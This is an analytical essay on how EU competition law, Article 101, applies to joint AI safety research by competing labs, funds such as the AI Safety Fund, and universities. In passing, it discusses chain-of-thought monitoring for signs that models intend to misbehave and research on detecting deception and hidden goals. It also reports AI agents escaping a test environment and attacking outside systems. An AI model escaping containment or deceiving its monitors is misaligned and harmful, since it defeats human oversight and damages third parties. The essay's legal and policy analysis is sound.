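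If AI labs copied the EUCAR condition and promised that joint results would not be directly usable in a specific model, the promise would restrict them less than it restricted carmakers. A ceramic that suits engines in general still needs years of engineering before it can be used in a particular engine, whereas a training method that suits language models in general may be ready for every lab's next model with little adaptation. Such a method would meet the condition as worded while being very close to the market. The labs would need a stricter condition, for example that the joint project will produce only findings and leave each lab to build its own tools from them. The Commission no longer approves agreements in advance, so the labs could not send regular reports to an authority that had approved the project, but they could keep the same records for their own use.

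### Where AI safety research falls

Of the four kinds of safety research, the study of how models work comes closest to basic research. The Commission's definition refers to "phenomena and observable facts" and does not require them to be natural, so the behaviour of a trained model should qualify. Research into how a model stores facts fits the definition well if the team would regard a clear answer as a success whether or not anyone used it.

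The July 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* is a good example of research far from the market. In it, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, discuss models that write out their reasoning before they answer. People, or other models, can read that reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues warn that this reasoning could become less informative if developers train a model heavily on results alone or reward it for reasoning that looks good, and that some future models may not reason in words at all. They ask researchers to find out how to measure whether written reasoning is informative, and what kinds of training make it less so.

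Most of these questions are about how something works, and nobody sells the answers as a product. The paper is also only a research agenda, much like the renewable energy companies' memorandum in the Commission's example, and does not commit any lab to a project. But Korbak and colleagues also recommend that developers evaluate how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. Each lab can follow that advice by itself. If the labs agreed not to release any model whose reasoning people could not read, they would be deciding together what to sell, and the underlying research's distance from the market would not take that agreement outside Article 101(1).

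Training methods are much further from basic research, as the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback illustrates. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to teach a system goals that are hard to write down as a formula. A person watched pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and chose the better clip. A second program learned from these choices to predict what people would prefer, and the system then trained to score well on the predictions. About 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The other experiments were mostly on simulated robots and old Atari video games.

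This was joint safety research by two organisations that already competed for researchers and results, and at the time it looked far from any market. OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI had made such models the default for its paying developers in January 2022, about four and a half years after the first paper. It launched ChatGPT, trained with the same method, that November. Anthropic and Google also used the method for their chatbots.

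An adviser in 2017 would have classified the robot experiments differently under each wording. The experiments were early, clearly short of industrial application, and far removed from exploitation. They were probably not basic research as the Commission now defines it, because the researchers mainly aimed to make a method work. Under the 2023 text they would have been an early innovation effort, and OpenAI and DeepMind would have had to consider the effect on innovation.

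They would very likely have passed. They published the method, other teams could use it, and both remained free to develop it separately, which they did. If they had instead agreed in 2017 to keep the method to themselves and not to work on alternatives, nobody could have measured any harm at the time, because there was no market for chatbots. By 2023 the agreement might have determined who could build a good one. This is a fair argument for the Commission's more cautious approach to early research, and also for the exception in the 1985 regulation, which would have applied to a promise not to work on alternatives.

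Even the study of model internals has moved closer to the market. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that the company's interpretability team had found a full explanation of a model's workings hard to reach and would now concentrate on safety work that could yield benefits within 18 months. The team had made better progress with tools that turn a model's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic was already building on these tools for monitors it runs in production, although the team did not think them reliable enough to be the main defence.

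A rival that joined Anthropic in improving such a tool could not easily call the project basic research. A joint attempt at the full explanation might now be easier to defend, because a leading team has publicly put its effort elsewhere to get results sooner. Such a project would probably attract university researchers more than product teams. Article 101 left Anthropic free to change its own priorities, but an agreement between labs to abandon the same line of research could fall within Article 101(1).

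Tests of dangerous behaviour are harder to classify as a group. One project might study why models sometimes behave better when they detect that they are being tested. The findings would be of interest even if no lab changed anything in response. Another project might design the tasks that each lab will run before releasing a model. This is not basic research. It is closer to the technical testing of products, which the block exemption includes in its definition of research and development. The cross-tests of 2025 were of the second kind, because OpenAI and Anthropic were examining models that customers could already use.

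Joint research on deployed safeguards is not remote from the market under any of these wordings, because a project to improve a misuse filter is research on an existing product. Some questions behind a filter may still be basic, such as why models trained to refuse a request in English sometimes accept it in another language. Labs could study such questions together and then build their own filters separately.

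### Purpose, content or time to use

The 1968 and 2011 wordings depended on the stage of the research and its distance from use. The EUCAR condition depended on what the project produced, and the 2023 definition depends mainly on the researchers' purpose. In a slow-moving industry these tests usually produce the same result, but in AI they can produce three different results for the same project.

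Purpose is the criterion best supported by the current text, and it gives a sensible result when research proves useful sooner than expected. If a team sets out to understand how models represent falsehoods, its purpose doesn't change because a colleague uses the results to build a lie detector six months later. But any lab can write "to acquire new knowledge" at the top of an agreement, so an authority would look beyond the wording to who proposed the project, whether product staff attend its meetings, and what would count as failure. If the partners would consider the project a failure without a working monitor, acquiring knowledge was not its primary aim.

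A sincere interest in safety is not enough to make research basic either. The definition requires that researchers primarily seek knowledge, but safety researchers often want to prevent harm. The two aims can go together, but a project to stop models from helping with cyberattacks has a practical use in view, however public-spirited it is. Labs that rely on the basic-research sentence should therefore be careful about promising safer products in press releases.

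Content is easier to check. A competition lawyer can look at what the labs will exchange and produce, and can tell a paper about a model's internals from software that customers' requests will pass through. But in this field a research tool can also be a product. A program that translates a model's internal activity into text is useful both to a researcher who wants to understand the model and to an operator who wants to catch it misbehaving. If content were the only test, labs could publish findings together but could hardly share the tools that produced them, and other researchers would find the results harder to check.

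Time to use is the least helpful of the three. Anthropic's 18 months is half the three-year ceiling for potential competition in the block exemption. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, two firms with finished prototypes expect to need about that long before they can sell. If every project that might reach a product in that time counted as close to the market, very little useful AI safety research would count as remote. The labs also cannot know in advance how long their research will take to reach a product. In 2017 nobody could have said whether training with human feedback would reach customers in two years, in five or never, and a method of comparable value would probably reach them much faster today.

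Putting joint research into products quickly does not by itself harm competition. If two labs publish a joint finding in March, and by June each has used it in a different way in its own model, customers have two improved products to choose from. Competition is harmed when the labs stop deciding separately what to do with the finding, or when one of them gives up a rival line of work because of the project. Distance from the market used to be a reasonable sign that neither would happen, because the partners still had plenty of time and work ahead in which they could make different choices. When that time shrinks to a few months, the sign is much weaker, and an authority has more reason to ask what each lab has agreed to do and not to do.

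A project's purpose probably decides whether it is basic research, with its content as the main evidence of that purpose. Time matters mostly for projects that fail this test, since the European Commission considers harm more likely when partners combine independent efforts that are close to launch. Time also affects how long an assessment stays valid, because the Commission judges agreements on the facts at any given point, and a material change in those facts can change the result. A chemical company might therefore review its agreement every few years, while two labs studying model internals might have to look again as soon as either starts to build a monitor from the joint work.

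A project with both aims may be easier to defend if the labs split it into two agreements. Under the first, they could jointly study how a model's internal activity relates to its behaviour, publish the results, and each develop its own monitor. If they also wanted to build a monitor together, they could do so under the second and assess that agreement as research on an existing product. An authority could still examine the two agreements together if the first served little purpose without the second.

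## Universities, nonprofits and commissioned research

AI labs can pay a university, charity or public institute to research a safety question, alone or jointly with other labs. Article 101(1) binds only undertakings and associations of undertakings, so it matters whether the research body is one of these. The funding terms matter more, because competing labs can restrict competition between themselves through a researcher who competes with none of them.

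### When a university or charity is an undertaking

In *Höfner* (1991), two recruitment consultants sued a company for their fee, and the outcome depended on the legal monopoly that Germany's public employment office had over such work. The Court of Justice held that the office was an undertaking. Finding staff for employers is an economic activity that private firms can also carry on, so the office's public status and funding made no difference. For the same reason, a university's or charity's statutes or lack of shareholders do not prevent it from being an undertaking.

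Economic activity means offering goods or services on a market, and buying them is not enough. FENIN, an association of companies that supplied Spanish hospitals with medical equipment, complained that the bodies running the national health service paid their bills very late. It lost in the EU courts in 2003 and again on appeal in 2006. The courts held that whether a purchase is an economic activity depends on what the buyer does with the goods. The health service used the equipment to treat patients free of charge, which was not an economic activity, so it did not act as an undertaking when it bought the equipment. Similarly, a university that spends millions on computing power for research it publishes freely probably does not act as an undertaking when it makes that purchase.

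*SELEX* dealt with research itself. Eurocontrol, an intergovernmental organisation for air traffic safety, paid companies to develop prototypes of air traffic control systems, acquired the prototypes and managed the intellectual property in them. SELEX, an Italian supplier of such systems, complained that Eurocontrol was abusing a dominant position. In 2006 the General Court, the EU's lower court, held that Eurocontrol was not acting as an undertaking in this work. Eurocontrol did not offer anything on a market by acquiring prototypes, and it licensed the rights free of charge. The court treated the lack of a charge as only one indication of this, and also relied on the fact that the licensing served Eurocontrol's public task of promoting technical development, with no separate commercial interest.

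The Court of Justice dismissed SELEX's appeal in 2009 and left the conclusion on research in place. It corrected the General Court on a different activity, Eurocontrol's advice to national administrations. The General Court had considered this advice economic, but the Court of Justice found it too closely linked to Eurocontrol's public task to be economic.

A public institute that funds safety research and lets everyone use the results for free looks much like Eurocontrol. A charity that does the same with money from AI companies can rely less confidently on the Eurocontrol case, because no state has given it a public task.

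Universities do both economic and non-economic work. The Commission's 2022 framework on state aid for research treats independent research with widely shared results as generally non-economic, and research services for companies as economic. British subsidy rules make a similar distinction. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) gives a research body that sells AI models as an example of a possible enterprise, and a university doing fundamental research without commercial sales as an example of a body that is not an enterprise. The same department can therefore be an undertaking when it tests a lab's misuse filter for a fee, but not when it studies language models on a public grant.

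Whether the university is acting as an undertaking can decide the case only where a single lab is involved. If it is not, its agreement with the lab involves only one undertaking, so Article 101(1) cannot apply. A lab can rarely rely on this, because research for a fee is usually an economic activity. Where two rival labs take part, the agreement already involves two undertakings, and the university's status affects only whether it could be liable too.

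### Industry bodies and facilitators

The European Commission defines an association of undertakings as a body through which undertakings of the same general type coordinate their conduct on the market. Nonprofit status does not prevent a body from meeting this definition, and neither does a stock market listing. In *MasterCard* (2014), the Court of Justice accepted that the payment company was still an association of banks after it was listed. The banks had kept collective power over essential decisions and shared MasterCard's interest in the fees they charged each other.

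The definition fits less well when the members have little in common. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) describes the Partnership on AI as a nonprofit with about 100 partners, including large technology companies, academic groups and campaigners such as Amnesty. If three AI companies agreed on something at one of its meetings, that would be an agreement between three undertakings, and an authority would not need to classify the whole body.

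Someone who only helps the companies coordinate can also be liable. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised cartel meetings for producers of heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics. It also collected and passed on sales data, and offered to mediate when the producers disagreed. In 2015 the Court of Justice upheld fines of €348,000 against it and held that Article 101(1) covers a firm that actively contributes to a cartel in full knowledge of the facts, even if its own business is elsewhere. The Court disagreed with Advocate General Wahl, who advised it on the case and had argued that AC-Treuhand could not restrict competition in the stabiliser market because it neither made nor bought stabilisers and so exerted no competitive pressure there.

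AC-Treuhand was itself an undertaking, since it sold its services, and it knew what the meetings were for. The judgment poses no risk to a university that lends three labs a seminar room for a talk on model internals. A paid research manager who collects and circulates the labs' planned release dates is much closer to AC-Treuhand's position, even if the only aim is to help everyone schedule their tests.

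### The Frontier Model Forum

The leading labs already have a joint body for safety work, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes it as an industry-supported nonprofit and lists one board member each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. To join, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, that it has a record of safety work, and that it intends to contribute.

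The Forum is very probably an association of undertakings. Its members compete in AI models, they fill its board, and much of its output is advice on how companies like them should manage risk. Most board members hold policy posts, which makes a careless conversation about prices less likely, but they still represent their companies.

An association does not infringe Article 101(1) merely by existing, and most of the Frontier Model Forum's published work looks harmless. It has produced classifications of safety tests, security guidance, and technical reports on how to assess a model's capabilities. It was also taking public comments until 21 December 2026 on a draft framework dealing with jailbreaks. Sharing a vocabulary for these subjects leaves each member free to decide what to sell.

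A brief from May 2025 goes a little further by describing an emerging industry consensus on the level of biological capability at which a model may need more assessment or stronger safeguards. The brief could count as a decision of the association even if it binds nobody. It probably does not restrict competition as long as each company remains free to act at a lower capability level and to choose its own safeguards. A rule that nobody should add safeguards before a model reaches the common level would be different, because it would stop members from competing to be safer.

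The Forum's members also signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI. The main risk may be to companies outside the Forum. The European Commission warns that exchanging commercially sensitive information can put competitors outside the exchange at a significant disadvantage. A small developer that cannot meet the membership criteria might hear of a new jailbreak weeks after its largest rivals have fixed it. The Forum intends to develop the arrangement to support work with the wider field, and promptly sharing fixes with non-members would largely address this concern.

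The Forum had operating revenue of only $3 million in the 2025 financial year, but its size would not cap a fine. Hua and Belfield note that fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Where an association's infringement relates to its members' activities, Regulation 1/2003 caps the fine at 10% of the combined turnover of the members active on the affected market.

### Research that a lab hands to outsiders

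In its Horizontal Guidelines, the European Commission discusses companies that outsource "previously captive" research, meaning work they used to do themselves. It gives this as an example of an agreement that may combine complementary assets, technologies and skills, provided the outside body, such as a research institute, academic body or specialised firm, is not active in exploiting research results. The Commission considers it normal for the company to hand over know-how and for the researchers to supply their results only to that company.

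The passage directly follows the rule that research agreements between non-competitors generally do not restrict competition unless one of them has market power, and is best read as applying it. The 2011 Guidelines, by contrast, stated that Article 101(1) did not apply to outsourcing of this kind because the partners complemented each other. A lab with a strong market position therefore has less assurance than it had before 2023 that research it commissions falls outside Article 101(1).

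Suppose a lab closes its in-house team for biological misuse tests and pays a university's biosecurity group to run them. The group sees an unreleased model and reports only to the lab. This doesn't weaken competition between labs, because the lab has only changed who does its testing. Competition could suffer if the lab had market power and the contract barred the group from testing for anyone else. Rivals might then struggle to get their own models tested if only a few groups in the world could do such tests well.

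For a deal between a lab and a university, lawyers are most likely to cite the Commission's second worked example. In that example, a major pesticide producer makes an ingredient and sells the finished pesticide. It pays a university to improve the ingredient, so that farmers can get the same yields from smaller quantities. The company does none of the research. It alone may exploit the results, while the university may use them only for further research.

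The European Commission resolves this example entirely under the R&D block exemption. The university sells neither pesticides nor their ingredients, so the two are not competitors and no market-share limit applies. The exclusive rights conflict with the block exemption's normal requirement that every party can both exploit the results and research them further. But the regulation makes an exception for academic bodies, research institutes and commercial research firms that agree to use the results only for further research. The agreement is therefore exempt if it meets the remaining conditions.

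In this example, the Commission does not reach the question of whether such a deal falls outside Article 101(1). It may well fall outside, given what the Commission writes about outsourcing, but a major producer could have market power, and the Commission does not say whether its exclusive rights would then restrict competition. The practical lesson for a lab is to preserve the university's right to do further research, since the regulation allows no restriction on it.

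Publishing AI research can come close to exploiting it, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with pesticides. Under the regulation, exploitation includes communicating the know-how that others need to make a product or apply a technology, and a paper that fully explains a new training method does roughly that. If the contract reserves all exploitation to the lab, the lab could argue that the university may not publish the paper, even though the university thought it had given up only the right to sell something. The parties can avoid this dispute by giving the university an express right to publish.

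### Framework agreements

The fourth example is a memorandum between renewable energy companies. The European Commission does apply Article 101(1) to it, but finds no restriction because the memorandum does not relate to a specific project. For the same reason, it is not a research agreement under the block exemption, even though it sets out governance rules, monitoring arrangements and a way for a firm to pay to exploit results that the others produced.

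Labs could use the same structure to fund outside research, with a general memorandum first and a separate contract for each university project. The memorandum would have to stay general. If it assigned deception research to one lab and cybersecurity research to another, the labs would have agreed who works on what, and a competition authority would have something specific to examine. Governance meetings also need some care, because a steering group that meets every month to discuss "priorities" will learn a good deal about what each lab is working on, even if no project starts.

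### Several labs, one university

When a second lab joins the contract, the agreement is usually between competitors, and much of what makes outsourcing safe no longer applies. The block exemption treats companies that jointly entrust research to a third party as doing joint research themselves. If they compete in products that the results could improve, they face a 25% limit on their combined market share, which the pesticide company did not. An agreement outside the block exemption needs an individual assessment. Whoever alleges a restriction has to prove it, but the labs should be ready to argue, for example, that the project is basic research or that none of them could have done it alone.

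The other risk is that the university passes information from one lab to another. A professor who tests unreleased models for two labs will know roughly what each can do and when it is likely to launch. This is harmful only if the information reaches the rival, perhaps through a shared progress report, a doctoral student who spends the summer at the other lab, or a well-meant remark that someone else is "already past that problem".

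*VM Remonts* (2016) concerned bids to supply food to schools in Latvia. A consultant had used one firm's bid to prepare competing bids for two others. The Court of Justice held that a firm is liable for an independent service provider's conduct if the provider acted under the firm's direction or control, if the firm knew of the anti-competitive aims that its competitors and the provider were pursuing and intended to contribute to them, or if it could reasonably have foreseen those aims and accepted the risk. A lab that gives its launch date to a research group, knowing that a rival funds the group and attends its meetings, would find it hard to claim that it could not have foreseen the rival learning the date.

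Two labs can commission research from the same university. If each has a separate contract and neither knows the details of the other's, there is no agreement between the labs. If they want a joint project, the university can assign confidential work to separate teams and give the labs only results that are ready for publication.

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, four members of the Frontier Model Forum, pay into a joint fund for outside research. The other contributors are the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists the fund at more than $10 million, and the annual report lists it at $12 million. A first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work that included biosafety tests and ways to detect deceptive behaviour. A second round in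 November 2025 gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients.

The choice of projects has moved closer to the labs. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund at first, and an earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's page described this administration as independent. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over and awarded the second round itself. Rival companies control the Forum's board, so an authority would want to know whether their representatives rank proposals together or leave this to staff and outside reviewers. Neither the annual report nor the fund's page explains this, who sees results first, or whether a funder can delay a paper.

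The outcomes of two of the grants are reassuring on access. SecureBio used its grant to build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, many with laboratory photographs, that measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. The Frontier Model Forum says that safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can all obtain it. If only the four companies had received the test, they would have had a tool for checking their models that their smaller competitors lacked.

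Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models give dangerous help with bacterial weapons. At the time of the annual report, the prompts and related papers were awaiting a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous. The review is a sensible precaution, but it would look less innocent if the funders carried it out and received the prompts in the meantime. An independent reviewer with written criteria would remove most of that doubt, and qualified developers outside the Forum could get access on the same conditions as its members.

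### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs a larger fund with a more open structure. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. Applications have since closed, and AISI thought a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. The backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, along with charities, private investors, and public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia. According to the UK government, OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and Amazon contributed up to £5 million of computing credits at launch.

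Four companies that compete in AI thus support the same researchers, but most of the features that would worry a competition authority are missing. AISI organises the programme, and giving out public research money is the kind of activity in which Eurocontrol did not act as an undertaking. The companies are undertakings, so the terms on which they take part still need checking.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. OpenAI joined the coalition only when AISI announced the winners. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that the company's grant pays for more of the projects that had already passed review and does not influence selection.

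The rules allow funders more influence than OpenAI apparently used. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder review and score applications by its own criteria. This is fine if the companies score separately. But if they discuss their scores, each would learn which lines of research its rivals consider promising, and they could together decide which to leave unfunded. The research agenda did not come from a committee of labs. UK AISI says it largely reflects what its own teams and their collaborators have worked on, and a board of mostly academic advisers guides its direction.

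The recipient owns the intellectual property, and the Alignment Project gets a free, worldwide, non-exclusive licence that it can sublicense. Companies outside the coalition can therefore still obtain a licence from the university. This is much more open than the pesticide contract, and it would be more open still if the project promised to sublicense to outsiders on the same terms as to its funders.

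An AISI researcher follows each project, typically through monthly calls, and AISI reviews the final report. A public official is therefore normally the first outsider to see results from government-funded projects. This is less certain when a company pays, because the standard government contract does not cover those grants. DSIT, AISI's parent government department, warns that recipients funded by other partners may get different terms.

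Publication rules also vary. UK AISI told applicants that it would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the funder and the type of project, and that projects backed by venture capital might face commercial limits. It is normal for an investor to want to protect a start-up's secrets, but a contract that let Anthropic or OpenAI hold back a university paper would deserve much closer scrutiny.

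A researcher's nonprofit status should not end the inquiry. One of the grantees, LawZero, is a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that is developing an AI system called Scientist AI. If LawZero planned to license the system to businesses, it would be exploiting its own research and could become a potential competitor of the labs. A funder's clause that confined it to further research could then keep a new product off the market, which goes beyond dividing tasks between a company and a university.

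### Exclusive access, vetoes and shared agendas

Exclusive access to results is normal when one lab pays one university, and usually harmless if the lab lacks market power. It is much riskier when the leading labs fund the work together, since the labs left out are likely to be smaller competitors. Even a short head start can matter, because six months of sole use could last until the next generation of models, though a month for the funders to check a paper for errors is easy to defend. A consortium can avoid the problem by publishing its results to everyone at the same time, or by licensing them to outsiders on the same terms as to its members.

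A publication veto is risky when competitors fund research jointly. If any funder can block a paper, a lab whose model performs poorly can hide this from customers, and its rivals may accept this because they expect the same favour later. Companies then have less reason to compete on safety. Funders have legitimate concerns about confidential data and dangerous details, which they can address through a fixed review period, say 30 days, in which they may ask the authors to remove specified material but cannot block the conclusions. An older OpenAI grant programme had simpler terms, requiring researchers to send a brief email every quarter and make their results public at the end.

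Setting the agenda together is harder to judge. The renewable energy companies had a common agenda, and the Commission found no restriction. An open call for proposals on a broad theme such as deception should also be safe, particularly if independent reviewers choose the winners and every lab remains free to fund the rejected proposals itself. The risk of a restriction is greater when the funders choose individual projects together and adjust their own research to match. If three labs pay a university to study how to detect hidden goals in a model, and each then closes its internal team because the university is doing the work, they have replaced three independent efforts with one, even if the university is reputable and sells nothing.

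## Whether pooling by the leading labs reduces competition to innovate

The European Commission starts from the position that research agreements rarely restrict competition if the partners do not also exploit the results jointly. Each partner then decides alone what to build with the findings, what to charge for it and when to launch it. Such an agreement is likely to do harm only if it restricts innovation competition, the rivalry between separate research efforts. Three labs would end that rivalry among themselves if they closed their own teams and relied on one joint project, even though they would still compete for customers. Most joint safety research does not go that far.

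The cross-tests of 2025 involved no joint exploitation, because each lab published its own report and remained free to apply what it had learned to its own models. If labs sold a misuse filter together, an authority would also examine prices and output in existing markets, where harm is more likely if one of the partners has market power. If the labs did no more than license the filter to outsiders, the Commission would consider them unlikely to shut competitors out.

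### What an authority would examine

In general, a research agreement can have restrictive effects only if one of the parties has market power in an existing market or if the agreement appreciably reduces competition to innovate. The European Commission sets no market share above which it assumes harm, and it considers the parties' strength in innovation as well as their sales. A lab with few customers but an outstanding research team can therefore matter a good deal to the assessment.

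When the research would improve an existing product, harm to competition is likely only if the parties have a strong combined market position, new firms would find it hard to enter, and the remaining competitors are too few or too weak to constrain the parties. Research on a minor part of a product is also unlikely to have much effect on the market for the whole product. A filter that catches rude language is a minor part of most AI models, but protection against malicious instructions hidden in emails may be why a bank chooses one model over another.

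An authority would then count the other organisations doing comparable research. Harm is generally unlikely if there are enough of them, but the Commission dropped its proposed minimum of three and does not say how many are enough. If n organisations work separately on a problem and k of them merge their projects into one, n − k + 1 separate efforts remain. This count treats all efforts as equal, but an authority would give less weight to a rival with a small team or no access to the most capable models.

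How close the projects are to launch also matters. At an early stage, nobody knows whether either would have produced anything, so it is hard to say what customers have lost.

Finally, it matters whether a party has dropped its own project. A clause that leaves everyone free to continue separate research is useful but not conclusive evidence. According to the Commission, coordination can restrict competition even if the contract does not limit independent research, for example because one party gives up its project and moves its staff to the joint one. Staff lists and computing budgets would show what happened to each lab's own work after the joint project began.

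### Two examples from the Guidelines

The European Commission analyses two examples of pooled research and reaches opposite conclusions. In Example 1, companies A and B have each invested heavily in a miniature electronic component that would meet an entirely new demand. Each has a prototype and expects to reach the market in about 18 months, and no other company is developing a substitute. They expect that the first component to launch will be a blockbuster and the second will never earn back its costs, but that both companies would make a considerable profit if they launched together. They therefore form a joint venture to develop A's prototype and produce the component for both companies, and B abandons its own prototype. They will sell the component separately and hope to launch it in less than a year.

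The Commission considers this agreement likely to restrict innovation competition, even though the companies would sell separately. B would probably have had its own product on sale after about 18 months, and the agreement removes the pressure on both companies to launch first. The block exemption would protect the agreement at first, because the companies do not compete in any existing product and so face no market-share limit. But an authority would probably withdraw that protection, since a launch some six months earlier is unlikely to make up for the loss of B's version.

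In Example 3, two makers of a vehicle component combine their efforts to improve it. They have 15% and 20% of the EU market and compete with three other significant manufacturers. A version of the component typically lasts three to five years, and in each of the last three years one of the major manufacturers has introduced a new version or an upgrade. The two companies will continue to make and sell the component separately. Their combined share of 35% exceeds the block exemption's 25% limit, so the Commission assesses the agreement individually. It concludes that the agreement is unlikely to restrict competition appreciably.

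Each agreement eliminates one independent project, so that loss cannot explain why the results differ. In Example 1, two projects become one, with no competitor left. In Example 3, five projects become four if each manufacturer has one. Market share would have been a poor guide, because the companies with 35% of a market are probably safe and the companies with no sales are not. If the three other manufacturers stopped improving their components, Example 3 would also go from two projects to one, and the Commission's answer would probably change even if the two companies' market shares stayed the same.

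The improved component in Example 3 would reduce fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions, but the Commission considers this only at the second step, under Article 101(3).

The date of the assessment can also affect the result. When a company cannot revive a project it has abandoned, the Commission judges the decision on the facts at the time. If the agreement was lawful because enough rivals were working on the problem, abandoning the project stays lawful even if those rivals later fail. AI labs may find it hard to rely on this, because a lab can store its code and often move researchers back to a problem within weeks. An authority might therefore decide that the lab could restart the project, and reassess the agreement once the last rival gives up.

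### Whether labs compete on safety

Counting research efforts makes sense only if they compete with each other, and people disagree about whether safety research efforts do. One view is that they do, because safety is part of a model's quality. In its decision on Microsoft's purchase of LinkedIn, the Commission recognised that privacy can be an important parameter of competition and can influence customers' choices. An October 2026 article on European Law Blog cites that decision and suggests that similar reasoning could apply to the technical choices companies make when they comply with AI rules.

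European Law Blog also argues that safety documents reveal a company's strategy. A risk assessment may show where a company thinks it is vulnerable and where it plans to spend money. Model documentation can show how mature a product is and what it cannot do. Rivals can use testing procedures to estimate a company's costs, and its plans for introducing safeguards may reveal a release date. If a lab has good commercial reasons to keep this information from its rivals, safety is presumably part of how it competes.

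The labs' behaviour offers some support for this view. In September 2026 Anthropic promised independent evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that within a day Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them similar access. This looks like one company matching a competitor's offer, but an authority could also read it as Constantin does, as the two labs agreeing a common commitment in public.

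The opposing view is that safety findings benefit everyone and give the lab that pays for them little advantage. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment, and hundreds of them attacked systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A full account of how the agents got out would help every lab secure its own tests and probably wouldn't make any product less competitive.

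If a lab pays the full cost of research that also protects its rivals' customers and the public, it will probably do too little of it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes this as a race to the bottom, in which each lab would be better off if all of them were careful, but being careful alone would put it at too great a disadvantage. The evidence comes largely from the labs and their former staff. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Jan Leike, who resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, leading labs signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The statement was about the pace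 of development, so it is only indirect evidence of how much labs spend on safety research.

Those who doubt that labs compete on safety can reasonably reply that privacy protects the person who chooses the service, while a customer has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon. They can also say that the documents on European Law Blog's list are sensitive mainly because they contain commercial facts, such as costs and release dates. A paper on why models deceive people need not include such facts.

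Those who believe that labs compete on safety can answer that a quality may matter to competition even when much of its benefit goes to people who don't buy the product. In 2021 the European Commission found that five carmakers had restricted technical development by agreeing not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Cleaner exhaust also benefits people who have never bought a car. The EU's top competition enforcer also seems unlikely to accept without evidence that rivalry makes AI more dangerous. *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (Perlman, 17 September 2026) reports the enforcer's view that competition reduces the risk.

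The second view seems right about accidents and much of the research into how models work. The first seems right about many deployed safeguards, because a business that lets a model handle its payments has good reason to care whether an attacker can take control of the model. Training methods and tests for dangerous behaviour fall somewhere between. For these, the answer may depend on what a lab tells its customers, since a lab that advertises its model as the safest on the market will struggle to persuade an authority that safety plays no part in competition.

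### Underinvestment and separate teams

The claim that labs underinvest in safety can mean that no lab would have run a particular project alone, or that each would have run a smaller or slower version, which pooling may eliminate. General evidence that competition reduces safety budgets does not distinguish between the two. To show that it would not have run the project alone, a lab would need more specific evidence, such as a budget request for the same experiment that its management rejected.

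Another argument for cooperation is that labs can share results and still do separate research. Felstead expects labs that work together on safety to keep competing on their other strengths. If seven labs study deception and three of them share their findings, there are still seven research efforts, provided each of the three keeps its own team. This argument is the most useful one for the labs because they can check it against their own records.

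Pooling may weaken innovation in two ways. Each lab may do less work if it expects to receive the others' findings, and the teams may converge on one method and stop trying alternatives. The Commission counts a loss of variety in future products as a possible restriction of competition. Convergence could also make AI less safe, because labs that all adopt the same test will all miss whatever it misses. Felstead says that joint testing can help labs find blind spots that one lab would miss, which is true as long as the labs bring different tests. A joint project can reduce the risk of convergence by publishing its results and leaving each lab to choose its own next experiment.

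The aim of avoiding a race also needs careful wording. In Example 1, the Commission holds it against the companies that they wanted to avoid a race, because the race was for the component they were developing. Felstead is worried about a race to release more capable models, in which labs cut corners on safety. Joint research into deception doesn't stop that race and may make it less dangerous. However, a lab that wrote in an email that the project would "stop us all racing to build the best monitor" would be describing something close to Example 1.

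### Whether fear of competition law deters useful work

Felstead argues that labs may avoid useful safety cooperation because they fear an antitrust case, even one they would win. The work at risk, according to the paper, includes joint tests, reports of accidents and near misses, and shared computing power, which could help smaller labs and keep safety experiments from losing out to commercial ones. Felstead notes that Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 which kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

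Felstead's paper concerns US law. American courts treat price-fixing and similar agreements as illegal in themselves, and judge most others under a "rule of reason" that weighs benefits against harms in a single inquiry. A lab could therefore defend a restrictive research project in the US by showing that the project made AI safer, but under Article 101 it could use that evidence only at the second step.

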